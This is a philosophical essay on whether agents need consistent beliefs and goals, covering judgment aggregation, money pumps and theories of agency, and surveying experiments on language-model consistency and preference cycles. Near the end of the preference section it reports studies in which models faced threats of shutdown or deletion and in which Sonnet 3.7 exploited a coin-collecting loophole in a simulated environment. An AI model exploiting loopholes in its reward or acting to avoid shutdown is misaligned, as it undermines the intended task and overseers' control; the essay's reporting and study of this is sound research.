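A group can contradict itself even when none of its members does. Christian List and Philip Pettit illustrate this problem in *Group Agency* (2011) with a standard example from legal theory. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant broke a contract. They must find for the plaintiff if the contract forbade a certain sale ($p$) and the defendant made that sale ($q$).

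| | $p$: the contract forbade the sale | $q$: the defendant made the sale | $p$ and $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but a majority accepts $p$, a majority accepts $q$ and a majority rejects "$p$ and $q$". If the court adopts all three majority views, it commits itself to both awarding damages and dismissing the case.

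List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem also affects procedures other than majority voting. No procedure always gives a complete and consistent set of group opinions on connected propositions like these if it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives every member equal influence and applies the same rule to every proposition.

A court can avoid the problem by voting only on $p$ and $q$ and deriving the verdict, in which case the plaintiff wins, or by voting only on the verdict, in which case the defendant wins. If it votes on one proposition at a time and sticks to its earlier decisions, the result depends on the order. If it accepts $p$ and then $q$, it has to accept "$p$ and $q$", which most judges reject. If it rejects "$p$ and $q$" first and then accepts $p$, it has to reject $q$, which most judges accept.

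List and Pettit argue that a group is an agent only if it can form attitudes of its own that are coherent enough to act on. It must therefore sometimes adopt an opinion that most of its members reject. In one procedure they describe, the members take a provisional vote on each question, check the result against earlier decisions and choose what to reverse if there is a conflict.

The argument that a group needs some procedure is convincing, but the procedure can prevent contradictions instead of finding them. A court that votes only on the premises never produces this contradiction. However, somebody has to work out in advance which questions are premises and which are conclusions, and that is easier for a court applying a statute than for a government that faces new questions every week.

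### The cost of checking everything

No known agent would meet a requirement to remove every contradiction from its beliefs. Cherniak (1988) illustrated this in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* by calculating how long it would take to check a set of beliefs with a truth table, which has one line for each way the propositions could be true or false. With $n$ logically independent propositions, the table has $2^n$ lines.

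Cherniak imagined an ideal computer that checks a line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ lines per second. The calculation allowed it 20 billion years, an estimate of the age of the universe at the time:

$$2.9 \times 10^{23} \times 6.3 \times 10^{17} \text{ seconds} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{41} \text{ lines}$$

A table for 138 propositions has about $3.5 \times 10^{41}$ lines, so the computer would not have finished it. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, as currently estimated, the computer could not have finished a table for 137 propositions either. A person has far more beliefs than that. Cherniak estimated that someone who reaches 70 has over two million memories of particular events.

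But truth tables are a very inefficient way to check consistency. Nobody needs one to see that 138 unrelated facts about different cities are consistent. Checking is also easy when every belief is a simple fact or a rule of the form "if this and this, then that", as in the library case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the general problem of testing whether propositions can all be true is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems that computer scientists believe have no quick solution. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle every case in full first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some".

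Human memory adds a more ordinary difficulty, which Cherniak discussed in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (1983). People can think about only a handful of things at once and retrieve the rest from long-term memory as if from a filing system, so they may never consider two beliefs from different files together. In Cherniak's example, a man called Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty and holds a lit match near the opening to see inside. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match has a flame. But he filed the first belief under ways to light fires and thinks of the match as a source of light, so he doesn't connect the two.

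The filing system is still sensible. Comparing every pair among two million memories, at one second per pair, would take more than 60,000 years. It would also miss the contradiction in the library case, which involves three beliefs.

### Reasonable contradictions

Gilbert Harman argued that even a person who has noticed a contradiction in their beliefs may be right to leave it unresolved. In *Change in View* (1986), he distinguished what a set of beliefs implies from what a person should infer. If the woman's beliefs imply that the library is open, she may have reason to drop one of those beliefs instead of concluding that it is open. Likewise, everything follows logically from a contradiction, but this gives nobody a reason to believe in the tiger.

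Harman concluded that someone who finds a contradiction in their beliefs, but doesn't have time to fix it or doesn't know how, may keep the beliefs and avoid relying on them together. Philosophers who study the sentence "This sentence is false" have been in this position for over two thousand years. They can derive a contradiction from principles about truth that look obvious, but they disagree about which principle to give up and still use the word "true".

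In the preface paradox, which Makinson presented in 1965, the contradictory beliefs are reasonable even with unlimited time to think. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. Knowing how such books usually turn out, the author also writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. These beliefs can't all be true. But if the book contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

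$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

So the author is right to expect an error but has no particular statement to withdraw. Cherniak pointed out that the number of beliefs matters. Someone who says "It is Tuesday, the library is open, and one of those two things is false" sounds irrational, but it is sensible for a person to admit that something among all their beliefs is false. Similarly, Perlis argues in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning* that when a machine reasons from defaults, meaning assumptions that hold unless something shows otherwise, it ends up with inconsistent beliefs, so handling inconsistency has to be central to a program with common sense.

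A good reply to the preface paradox is that belief comes in degrees. An author can coherently be 99% confident in each statement and 99.996% confident that at least one is wrong. The contradiction appears only when the author rounds these probabilities up to plain beliefs. This reply preserves coherence as an ideal but makes it no easier to achieve, since checking a large set of probabilities is at least as hard as checking a set of plain beliefs.

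### How much is enough

Cherniak proposed a weaker condition, that an agent must be able to eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the contradictions that arise among its beliefs. Requiring the agent to notice the contradictions that matter would be too strong, as Smith's case shows. His mistake was very serious, but he was still acting when he held up the match, because he was trying to find out whether the tank was empty.

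"Some" may be too weak in another way. If psychologists could discover that any given inference is too hard for some creature, then a rational creature could find intricate contradictions but see nothing wrong with "it is raining and it isn't". *The Universality of Logic* disagrees with Cherniak and argues that no such creature is possible, because every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. That seems plausible for the simplest contradictions, for Davidson's reason that it is hard to say what a creature believes about the rain if it accepts both.

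Some philosophers think rationality requires an agent to be able to detect errors in its beliefs, rather than to keep them all coherent. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, begin with a student called Alice who waits for a bus that the company cancelled the day before. Waiting won't get her to the university, but she isn't being irrational, because she falsely believes the bus is coming. They argue that we can't explain how rational agents fail without accepting that agents can misrepresent their situation. They add that an agent stays rational through its capacity to spot incoherence in its beliefs, since keeping all of them coherent would take too much computation.

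Jerry Fodor contrasted people with frogs in their ability to discover their own mistakes. Macbeth may be startled by a dagger that isn't there, but he can find out that he was mistaken. A frog that snaps at a pellet because it looks like a fly has, according to Fodor, no way to tell the difference. Davidson went further and held that a creature is truly in error only if it can recognise the error.

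Bielecka and Miłkowski give the example of the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by letting in less steam when the engine runs fast. It responds to the difference between the actual and the desired speed, but it can't detect that its measurement is wrong. A more advanced controller could check for such errors by comparing two independent speed indicators. Bielecka and Miłkowski count a mechanism as representing something only if it is sensitive, in this or a similar way, to whether its information is accurate.

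A thermostat with two thermometers could easily detect a conflict in its information about a room, using a rule to sound an alarm when the readings differ by more than three degrees. It couldn't tell which thermometer was wrong, but with three it could ignore the one that disagreed with the other two. If error detection takes no more than this, it is too simple to make something an agent. If it takes more, such as an understanding that a belief can be false, then few animals have it. Requiring it for agency would then exclude the frog that snapped at the pellet, even though the frog was surely hunting.

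Bielecka and Miłkowski define an agent as anything that can pursue goals, and they don't require it to detect errors. They allow that some agents get by on simple tracking, such as following a trail of glucose through water. Their argument is best read as applying to agents that act on beliefs and learn from mistakes. They also observe that many trained neural networks detect no discrepancies in use because the networks no longer change. But a frozen network could still detect a discrepancy by using fixed weights to compare two of its inputs, just as the thermostat does with fixed wiring.

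### Consistency in language models

Language models are a natural test case because they can produce statements that contradict one another. In 2024, Bryan Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models on belief revision, using a dataset called Belief-R. The dataset builds on an experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, in which people read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write. Most conclude that she will study late. When they also read that she will study late if the library stays open, many withdraw this conclusion because the library might close early.

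In Belief-R, some added statements call for withdrawing an earlier conclusion and others don't. The models generally struggled to revise their conclusions when they should have, and those that were better at it often did worse when they should have kept them. Page's test for change involves a similar trade-off between delay and false alarms. The scores are out of date because models have improved so much since 2024, but a test with only cases that call for revision would still reward a model that gave up its beliefs too easily.

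*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares the consistency of models' answers with that of human survey respondents. One model, Scout, repeated its answer to an identical question about 93% of the time and gave contradictory responses to opposing personality items about 21% of the time. Both rates were higher than people's. So a model can give very stable answers to each question while its answers to different questions contradict each other. The 21% may overstate the problem, because someone can be talkative with friends and quiet at work, and agree with both descriptions.

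Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These five averaged 86% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

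A model can fail the stricter test by giving the same wrong answer every time, so the lower figure does not measure how often a model contradicts itself. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, mostly failed in this way. Over four tries at the same question, it was right every time in 97.5% of cases, wrong every time in 2.1%, and gave a mixture of right and wrong answers in only 0.4%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave a mixture in 31% of cases.

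When a model gives a mixture of answers across repeated tries, each answer comes from a separate run with no access to the others, so the model can't detect that they disagree. Even a mixture is therefore not quite a contradiction among beliefs, and is more like getting different answers from two people.

Kelly and colleagues also found contradictions within single answers. They used another model to classify the errors, and it attributed 132 of them to slips in carrying out simple procedures on text. In 42 of these, the tested model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. It could have caught the mistake just by comparing two lines of its own response. Most of the 132 slips came from the smallest models.

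## Whether an agent needs consistent goals

A system can undermine its own goals even if all its beliefs are true. A robot vacuum cleaner might have two goals, a clean floor and a full battery, and always work on whichever it is further from achieving. It leaves the charger to clean, uses a little power on the way, turns back to charge, gains a little power and sets off again. Every move serves one of its goals, but the floor stays dirty and the battery never fills. It would avoid this if it had a rule to keep cleaning until the battery is down to 20% and then keep charging until the battery is full.

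The cleaner's goals are compatible, since it could achieve both by pursuing them in turn. But it lacks coherence among its goals, because it does not trade them off steadily enough to keep its actions from undoing one another.

### Paying to go in a circle

Philosophers and economists usually study this problem through preferences. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 units, and a trader makes it three offers.

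| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 9 |
| 2 | C | B | 8 |
| 3 | B | A | 7 |

The system now has the item it began with and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

Cyclic preferences like these can arise from reasonable motives. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In both cases they prefer less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three because they have a sweet tooth.

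One reply is that a system with foresight would not complete the cycle of trades. If it knows all three offers in advance, it can work backwards from the last. It would pay to swap B for A at the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 7 units. Refusing the second would leave it with C and 9 units, which it prefers. It therefore makes only the first trade, paying 1 unit for something it likes better than what it had.

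But Gustafsson gives another sequence of offers in which foresight leads the system into the loss. It again starts with A, and the offers stop as soon as it accepts one:

1. It can pay 1 unit to keep A.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B at no cost.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C at no cost.

At the third offer, the system would take C because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, so it would take B, which it prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would then leave it with B, so it pays 1 unit for A, which it prefers to B even at that price. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

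Another way out is to plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer the plan requires the system to keep A when it would rather have C. The plan was meant to avoid paying for A, but by then nobody is asking the system to pay. If the system changes its preferences to fit the plan, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because its preferences are no longer cyclic.

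The objection to sticking with a plan seems too strong. People often keep a resolution after they have stopped feeling like it, partly because someone who never does so can't rely on their own plans. Gustafsson would answer that if people care about this, their preferences should already include it. In an artificial system, an engineer could add a rule against paying for anything the system already has, which would prevent this loss but leave the cycle in place.

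A system could also refuse all trades, but it would then miss good trades as well as bad ones. It would also be hard to say in what sense it preferred C to A if it would never give up even something small to get C.

Gustafsson concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational because they could force someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. This holds even if nobody ever makes the offers that would lead to such a loss. Gustafsson does not try to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm, which would depend on how often a trader makes the right offers in the right order. Similarly, the research group AI Impacts concludes that such arguments suggest some pressure on advanced AI systems to become coherent but don't imply that they must be.

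The money pump doesn't support the claim that an inconsistent system isn't an agent, because it works only on a system that chooses based on its preferences.

### Shea's argument from internal representations

The philosopher Nicholas Shea connects consistency to agency more directly in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025). He begins with accounts that attribute goals to a system based on its behaviour over some period, as Dennett's intentional stance does. If the vacuum cleaner turned round every few seconds for ever, that pattern would predict its movements better than the goal of cleaning floors would. Such accounts therefore attribute goals only to systems whose behaviour already has some coherence. Biologists also assume some coherence when they explain an organism's traits by treating it as if it were a rational agent.

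Other, realist accounts treat goals as internal states that really exist and that the system uses in its calculations. A researcher could find a state in the cleaner that represents a clean floor and, independently, another that represents a full battery. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe this as ascribing representations piecemeal. On a realist account, the two goals could undo each other indefinitely, even if the cleaner calculated a perfect route every time it changed direction.

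Shea argues that real agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their goals somewhat coherent, and that realist accounts should therefore include such mechanisms. Shea treats agency as having several dimensions, including how sophisticated a system's means of pursuing goals are. The sophistication of its mechanisms for coherence would be another dimension, rather than a requirement for being an agent.

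In *Representation and Agency*, a summary from April 2026, Shea gives the example of wanting both food and social status. Someone at a buffet holds back because their friends will think less of them for gorging. If they gorge ten minutes later anyway, they lose both the food they passed up and their friends' good opinion. To avoid this, they have to keep the relative importance of the two goals roughly constant over time.

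Shea adds that a system needs mechanisms that keep it coherent more as its machinery for pursuing goals becomes more complex. A bacterium that swims towards food has few ways to work against itself. A system with 20 goals has 190 pairs of goals that might conflict, and if it also plans a month ahead, it can make a commitment today that ruins next week's plan. Engineers who want to build agents will therefore have to design or train them to be coherent.

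Part of this argument concerns only performance, since a system that keeps reversing itself will achieve little. Shea's conclusion about agency also needs the premise that coherence mechanisms are characteristic of agents. A realist could reject that premise and say that the cleaner that keeps reversing itself is a badly designed agent. The best reason to accept the premise is that, without a way to settle its conflicts, the cleaner looks like two devices sharing a set of wheels, each with its own goal, and it is unclear whether the machine as a whole is trying to do anything.

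### Having one goal and settling conflicts between several

A system can behave consistently without any mechanism for coherence. The chess program never works against itself as the cleaner does, but only because winning is its single goal and there is no other goal to trade off against it. It does have to weigh a captured rook against the safety of its king, and it can do so by estimating how each affects its chance of winning.

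Someone with several goals may also be consistent because the goals happen not to conflict. A hiker who wants exercise and beautiful views gets both on a steep path up a mountain. An observer learns whether the hiker can settle a conflict only when the path divides into a steep route without views and a flat route with them. If the hiker then walks back and forth between the two routes until dark, the hiker was consistent earlier only because one path happened to satisfy both goals.

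A nurse whose patients all call at once needs some way to decide whom to help first and to keep to that decision long enough to help anyone. Shea's proposed dimension measures this ability, so the nurse scores higher on it than the chess program, even if the program is more consistent.

A designer can also settle conflicts between goals in advance. If engineers train the cleaner with 1 point for each clean square and a 50-point penalty for a flat battery, they have fixed how much cleaning is worth the risk of a flat battery. The cleaner then behaves coherently as long as those numbers suit its surroundings. It may still be unable to handle a goal the engineers left out, such as not waking the baby.

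### Korsgaard on unity

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard makes the stronger claim that a movement is an action only if it comes from the person as a whole and not just from some desire inside them. On her view, people make themselves whole by choosing according to principles, so acting unifies an agent. She compares this to the way a giraffe keeps itself in existence by eating leaves. A person doesn't have to be fully unified before they can act, just as a giraffe doesn't have to be complete before it can eat.

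She considers a person who acts without any principle, always following the desire of the moment with no commitment to doing the same in similar circumstances tomorrow. She argues that nothing would distinguish this person from a series of desires, and that the actions would belong to nobody.

Her example is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. He sees an interesting book in a shop window and goes in, but before he finds it he meets a friend and agrees to have a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. Each new decision makes sense at the time but stops him from carrying out the previous one.

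Shea and Korsgaard would both say that something is wrong with Jeremy's evening. For Shea, Jeremy's mechanisms for coherence have worked poorly. These mechanisms could be unconscious, and in a machine an engineer could have designed them. Korsgaard thinks an agent's unity has to come from the agent's own activity, and that without this unity there is no action at all.

### Weakness of will

People often act against their own judgement of what would be best, which philosophers call weakness of will. In Davidson's 1970 example, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He weighs his health against his comfort and decides that, this once, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway.

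A person who is not fully unified can still brush his teeth intentionally. He wants clean teeth, believes that brushing will clean them, and finds his way to the bathroom. If only a fully unified person could act, he would not be acting, and neither would a smoker who has resolved to quit and then walks to the shop for cigarettes.

Korsgaard accepts that people do such things and calls them defective actions. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the claim as a test of agency. If a badly unified person like Jeremy still acts when he walks to the bar, then unity is a standard for judging actions, and something less than unity is enough to distinguish them from outputs.

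Weakness of will is easier for Shea to accommodate, since Shea says substantial incoherence is normal in people. The smoker also has many ways of dealing with it, such as throwing away the lighter, telling friends about the resolution and avoiding the shop, though they don't always work. A spider probably contradicts itself less than the smoker, but it would have fewer ways to cope if it acquired a new goal. On Shea's view, the smoker ranks higher on this dimension despite the relapses.

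Economists have tried to measure how inconsistent people are. One measure, discussed in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), is how much money someone could extract from a shopper with inconsistent preferences. In the paper's worked example, a shopper buys one basket of goods for 11 when a second basket would have cost 8. On another occasion, the shopper buys the second basket for 9 when the first would have cost 7. Each time, the shopper pays extra for the basket they turn down the other time. A trader who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to the shopper at its higher price would make 5, a quarter of the 20 the shopper spent.

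The shopper's tastes may have changed between the two occasions, in which case neither choice was a mistake. Either way, the shopper is an agent. Requiring perfectly consistent goals would exclude nearly everyone, so a plausible standard can require only some coherence, or some means of restoring it.

### Testing language models for cycles

Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments on whether language models choose consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three outcomes, because two of the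 eight ways to answer the three questions are cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

The rate depends on what the models compare. When models judged which of several long answers to a question was best, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Mazeika and colleagues only asked models for opinions, so the models didn't have to act on their answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose and answered one question from each of 900 pairs. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. The models also had recognisable preferences. For example, they were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, like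 sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

Some of the weaker models often picked an option because of its position. The positions were random, so a model that always picked the first option would produce as many cycles as one that tossed a coin. When Wang and colleagues removed the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with tasks from various occupations, removing the biased models left no clear trend. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all 20 models, arguing that cyclic choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That describes the models' behaviour fairly, but a habit of picking the first option is very different from a conflict between goals.

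The way options are presented can affect even capable models' preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings contained almost no cycles. But moving an investment on the menu, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how much a model favoured it. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent between the options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports larger effects: some of the 30 models tested reversed their choice between a short-term and a long-term option when the two swapped places.

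### Several rankings in one model

Researchers usually treat cycles as random noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose that it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
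- C over A over B

The agent will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. These preferences form a cycle, much as three judges who are each consistent can together produce an inconsistent verdict.

To test this, they asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. If choices came from one ranking with the same noise for every item, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition more than chance could explain. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

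Even a single ranking can violate this condition if some items are noisier than others, and Mazeika and colleagues used a statistical model that allows this. But unequal noise couldn't produce a true cycle like the one with the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings best explained each model's choices. For the runaway car, the estimate was 1 for Gemma 4 31B, nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and about 2.6 for human participants. The researchers suggest that the rankings may represent distinct systems of value, which models pick up from the many people who wrote their training data. But the estimate for one model was also nearly five when the choices were about city populations, where there is only one correct order and values are irrelevant. At least some of the rankings must therefore reflect something else, such as different sources of error.

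### Whether preferences carry over to new choices

A model could avoid cycles on a fixed list and still choose inconsistently when the options changed slightly. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 100 "ladders", each containing seven versions of a statement ordered from worst to best. Models chose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers one outcome to a rival should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the rival, so its choices should never shift toward the rival as the versions improve.

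On average, the models met this condition in 59.5% of cases, and the best, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, did so in 80.1%. But when the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three models in that family, including the smallest, which went from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

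The test is harsh because a model fails a ladder for even a small drop in preference, such as choosing the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48%. If the six steps of a ladder were independent, a score of 59.5% would mean that the models got about 92% of the steps right. The test is also lenient, because a model passes if the ladder has no effect on its choices, since its preference then never falls. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had also written the ladders, because its choices changed little between the worst versions and the best.

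A consistent ranking of outcomes may not amount to a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of various nationalities. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the writer ranked highly beat those for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

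The models could write better, since an instruction stressing the importance of doing well produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but that would not easily explain why harmful causes made a difference. So the rankings seem to describe how the models answer questions about outcomes more than what they work towards. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in strategic games, where models favoured their own payoff more than their answers to direct questions suggested.

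Shea's argument concerns trade-offs between goals. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, 2025) tested such trade-offs in eight models by varying what was at stake for them, with threats such as shutdown or deletion. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and threat showed a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Those 26 are not necessarily evidence of incoherence, because a model that always gives one goal priority has no reason to change its choice as the stakes rise.

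A model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when asked about each pair in a separate run. This does not show that a trader could take its money by charging for each swap, because in a single conversation the model could see that the third trade would return the item it started with and refuse it.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) came closer to testing how a model settles a conflict as it acts. Claude models moved between rooms in a simulated environment, where they could earn coins or read material they preferred. Some found a loophole for collecting coins. Sonnet 3.7 used it without sign of difficulty. In several runs, Opus 4 wrote at length about a conflict between the loophole and its values, and in one run it barred itself from visiting more rooms.

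## Language models and the systems built on them

A language model is a neural network that receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and can repeat these steps to produce whole pages. Most products sold as AI agents contain a language model. But developers train these models differently and build different software around them, so the same failed action can have very different consequences.

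### One failed booking in five systems

Suppose someone wants a train ticket for 25 April, and the model writes the date as 04/25. The railway's website puts the day first, so it rejects the date with an error message.

A model trained only to predict text can write a booking request, but nothing sends it to the railway. A person could copy the request into the railway's website and paste the error message back into the text. The model would then probably change the date from 04/25 to 25/04, because its training data contain many texts in which somebody gets an error and fixes it. The correction lasts as long as the error message stays in the input. In a new conversation, the model is as likely to write 04/25 as it was before.

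Developers can train such a model further on outcomes, using reinforcement learning. In that case the failed booking happens during training, on a copy of the website. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training program compares the reward $G$ for each attempt with the rewards for the whole group:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{G - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

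If six of eight attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, each success gets an advantage $\hat{A}$ of about 0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a failed booking also makes its correct steps less likely, such as choosing the right station. Over many attempts this averages out, because successful attempts also include the right station. The change affects every later copy of the model. But developers usually end the training before customers use the model, so a booking that fails after that does not change the weights.

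A tool-using system adds a program, called the runtime, that sends the model's request to the website and puts the website's reply into the model's input. The model receives the error message without anyone pasting it, and the system tries again with 25/04. It will probably get the date right for the rest of the session, but the correction is lost when the session ends or the runtime deletes old text to save space.

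A system that can also keep notes can write "this railway puts the day first" in a file that the runtime adds to the input of later sessions. The correction then lasts until someone changes the note, even if the railway redesigns its website.

Finally, engineers can let a system update its weights in use by training it on its own failed and successful bookings. It then needs neither the note nor the error message, and the change lasts until later training reverses it. The change may also spread to cases where it is wrong, so that the model starts putting the day first on American websites. New training can also destroy old skills. Butlin mentions that DQN learned each Atari game separately and lost the ability to play one game when it learned another.

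### How a network can learn with fixed weights

In the tool-using system, the network writes 04/25 before the error and 25/04 after it, though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. The best reason to consider it learning is that a network can carry out a learning procedure in its working state, the temporary numbers it calculates from its input. The change in output alone leaves room for doubt, because a pocket calculator also gives different answers to different inputs.

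Most language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. At each point in the text, attention compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up their information, giving more weight to closer matches. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simple form of attention can do the same calculation as an ordinary learning program.

Suppose the input contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow an unknown rule $y = wx$, and then a new $x$ without its $y$. A learning program could start with $w = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent, the standard method for reducing errors. With a step size of $\eta$, its new estimate is $w = \eta \sum x_i y_i$, so it predicts

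$$y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

Attention can get this result without changing a stored $w$. It multiplies the new $x$ by each earlier $x_i$ and uses the products to weight the $y_i$. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), $\eta$ is 0.2 and the new $x$ is 3, the result is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which fits the rule "double it". If the pairs are (1, −1) and (2, −2), the same calculation gives −3, which fits the rule "change the sign". The model's weights contain only the procedure for finding a rule, so the model doesn't keep the rule once the input is gone.

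Von Oswald's team also found that small transformers trained on many such problems behaved almost exactly like this. A large language model may correct a date quite differently, but the result shows that a transformer can learn while its weights stay fixed.

A network can also learn from rewards without changing its weights. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on many pairs of levers with different payoffs, giving it its last action and reward as input each time. They then froze the weights and gave it a new pair of levers. The network tried both and settled on the one with the higher payoff. It used a way of learning about levers that was stored in its weights, and kept what it learned about the new pair in its working state.

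A frozen network with a working state can therefore adapt in a way that the frozen Q-learning system can't. Whether this counts as a change in its policy or only in its memory depends on where an observer separates the two, as with the rat that learns to press a lever. In practice, the important limits on this adaptation are how long the working state lasts and whether training has prepared the network for the kind of change it meets.

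The table shows what each system can do once people are using it.

| System | Learning from outcomes | Detecting change | Resolving contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only to predict text | Only from results that someone adds to its input | Only if its input shows the change | Can point out a conflict in its input, but can't check who is right |
| Model further trained on outcomes | The same, though it also learned from outcomes in training | The same, though training may have rewarded it for noticing changes | The same, though training may have rewarded it for correcting itself |
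| Model using tools in a loop | Until the session ends | Can try an action again to see if it still works | Can look up which of two claims is true |
| The same with lasting notes | Across sessions, if it uses the right notes | Can compare new results with old notes | Can correct its notes, but they may conflict with each other |
| Model that updates its weights in use | Until later training reverses it | Can compare new results with its expectations, but may only drift towards the new ones | Has no list of beliefs to correct, so old and new may coexist |

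Notes create a new way to fail, because they can become outdated. Suppose the railway switches to putting the month first, while the system's note still puts the day first. For a journey on 25 April, the website rejects 25/04, and the system has a reason to correct the note. For a journey on 3 April, the system enters 03/04, and the website sells it a ticket for 4 March. No error message appears, so the system will find the mistake only if it compares the ticket with the request.

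### From predicting text to pursuing outcomes

In 2022, Butlin argued that models trained only to predict text are not agents. Such a model learns by predicting the next word of an existing text, then receiving the real next word, whatever it predicted. Its outputs never affect its later inputs during training, so it can't learn to write one word for the sake of what it could write afterwards. When the model is used to generate text, each word it writes does become part of its input.

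Butlin argues that translation programs that compare several complete sentences before producing one aren't planning, because they pick the most probable sentence without considering its effect on what comes next. But Butlin thought that text prediction could be a step towards agency. A chatbot that could predict how a person would respond to each possible answer, and judge which response was best, could choose its words for their effects.

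Developers had already trained some models on outcomes by then. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, with rewards based on people's judgements of its answers. If each complete answer counts as one output and doesn't affect the next question, this training is close to the bandit problems that Butlin excludes. Developers have since trained models on long tasks in which each action changes the next input.

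In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used several such tasks, including Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. A small language model solved 2.6% of the puzzles before training, 11.2% after ordinary GRPO and 38.3% after the team's own version of the training. The model received a reward only at the end of a puzzle, so it had to learn to choose early pushes for what they made possible later.

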